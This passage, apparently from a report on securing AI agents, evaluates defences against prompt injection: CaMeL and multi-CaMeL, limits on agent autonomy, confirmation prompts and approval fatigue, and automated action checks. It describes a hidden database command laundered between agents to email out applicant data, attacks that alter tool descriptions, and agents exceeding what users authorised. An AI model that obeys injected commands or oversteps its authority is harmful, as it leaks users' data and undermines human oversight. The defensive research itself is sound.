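CaMeL stopped almost every attack on AgentDojo but halved the number of completed tasks. That loss is much larger than *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests when it describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. On DTap, CaMeL prevented only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, possibly because an attack can succeed by corrupting data that a permitted step uses.

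RATION has the best balance in the table, but its designers ran the comparison. They also set some of its limits using records of similar tasks from the same benchmarks, and a new office wouldn't have such records at first. When they optimised attacks against RATION on DTap's telecom tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most successful attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions brought the rate down to 1.2%.

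### Data that turns into an instruction between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to protect a group of agents even when it protects each one individually. They set up three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden command to email the information to an outside address.

The first agent fetched the records and the second summarised them, and both treated the command as data. The second agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeyed the command. This is laundering, and it happened even though the software correctly identified which agent had sent each message.

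In multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, agents send instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any program that puts text from a tool into an instruction. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so these attacks were not a hard test for the best models. A better reason for confidence in multi-CaMeL is that the attacker's text never reaches the planning model.

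Both versions of CaMeL considerably reduced usefulness, though less so for better models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

### A limited scope of autonomy

OpenAI's agreed scope of autonomy limits the damage from a false instruction even if the agent believes it. Besides the budget and deadline described earlier, OpenAI prohibits high-risk activities, such as acquiring resources or creating sub-agents, unless the agent's instructions explicitly authorise them. OpenAI also wants the agent to prefer actions that are easy to undo. If a user asks to delete old promotional emails, the agent should offer to archive them instead.

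Making an action reversible lowers h, and so lowers the confidence the agent needs. If the harm of deleting the wrong emails is 20 times the benefit of deleting the right ones, the agent has to be 95% sure. If the harm of archiving the wrong ones is only a quarter of the benefit of archiving the right ones, 20% is enough.

OpenAI gives no measurements of how well agreed scopes work, but Du and colleagues tested similar limits on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. Ordinary code, rather than the model, enforced the limits. Limits on individual actions, taken from the user's request, reduced the attack success rate from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding limits on totals, such as the number of emails sent, reduced it to 9.1%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 68.3% to 65.0%, well within the margin of error.

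### Confirmation and approval by habit

Before taking an action that nobody can undo, the agent can ask the owner to confirm by a separate route, such as a prompt on her phone that shows the payee and amount. A thief who controls only her email can't answer the prompt. But the owner might approve the thief's payment if she doesn't read it.

People often don't read such prompts carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

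A confirmation this unreliable helps little. In the earlier example, with p at 55% and h at 20b, an owner who catches 13.6% of false instructions only reduces the average loss from 8.45b to about 7.3b. Asking her is better than refusing only if she catches at least 95% of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, and they saw the prompts inside the coding tool, so an owner who gets a rare payment request on her phone would probably do better. An operator should still measure how many false instructions owners catch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals, blocked before they can do harm, to see whether reviewers notice.

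Anthropic's alternative is an automated check that compares each proposed action with what the user has said. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, so hidden text in them can't influence it. In tests of that earlier version, it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the cases it missed, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

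Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. Sub-agents create a further difficulty because the managing agent acts as their user, so every task it gives them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the check when the managing agent delegates a task, while the software can still distinguish the agent's decision from the user's request.

Asking less often may make people more careful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to interrupt a long task by weighing the time spent on checks against the time needed to redo work after a mistake. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred these occasional checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

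Operators can also remove the need for many prompts. One way is to run the program in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Another way is to sort actions by how much damage each could do and whether anyone could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that does this, blocking some actions outright, allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a person.

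Letting users switch off the prompts is riskier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. An agent also shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking, because repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Attackers could also tire reviewers out on purpose, a tactic anticipated in Google DeepMind work that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites.

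### Uses for a weak signal of origin

A system that is too unsure of an instruction's origin to obey it can still ask the user about it. Latif and colleagues tested this with recordings in which some commands were not meant for the voice agent. They added a separate step that chose whether to act, ask, wait or stay silent, based on who was speaking and to whom. The agent wrongly acted on 41% of side talk without this step and 7% to 10% with it. It still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming that users answered its questions successfully. Nobody in the recordings was trying to fool the agent, so the signals would be less useful against someone who imitated the owner's voice.

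An operator can limit that danger by using the signal only to add checks. For example, the agent could always confirm payments above $500, and also confirm smaller ones if the request looks machine-written. An attacker who makes his request look human avoids the extra confirmation, but he is no better off than if the agent had no detector. This protection disappears if the operator comes to rely on the detector and raises the $500 limit.

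A weak signal can also help decide which requests a person reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and contrasts a system that asks for five approvals a day with one that asks for five hundred. In the earlier example, a detector's flag multiplied the odds that a request was illegitimate by about 2.2. If 1% of requests are illegitimate, a reviewer who checks 100 at random will find one on average, while one who checks 100 flagged requests will find about two. The potential harm of a request will often be a better guide, since a reviewer gains little by checking who wrote a request to rename a file. Some checks should be random, because an attacker who knows what the detector looks for can avoid being flagged.
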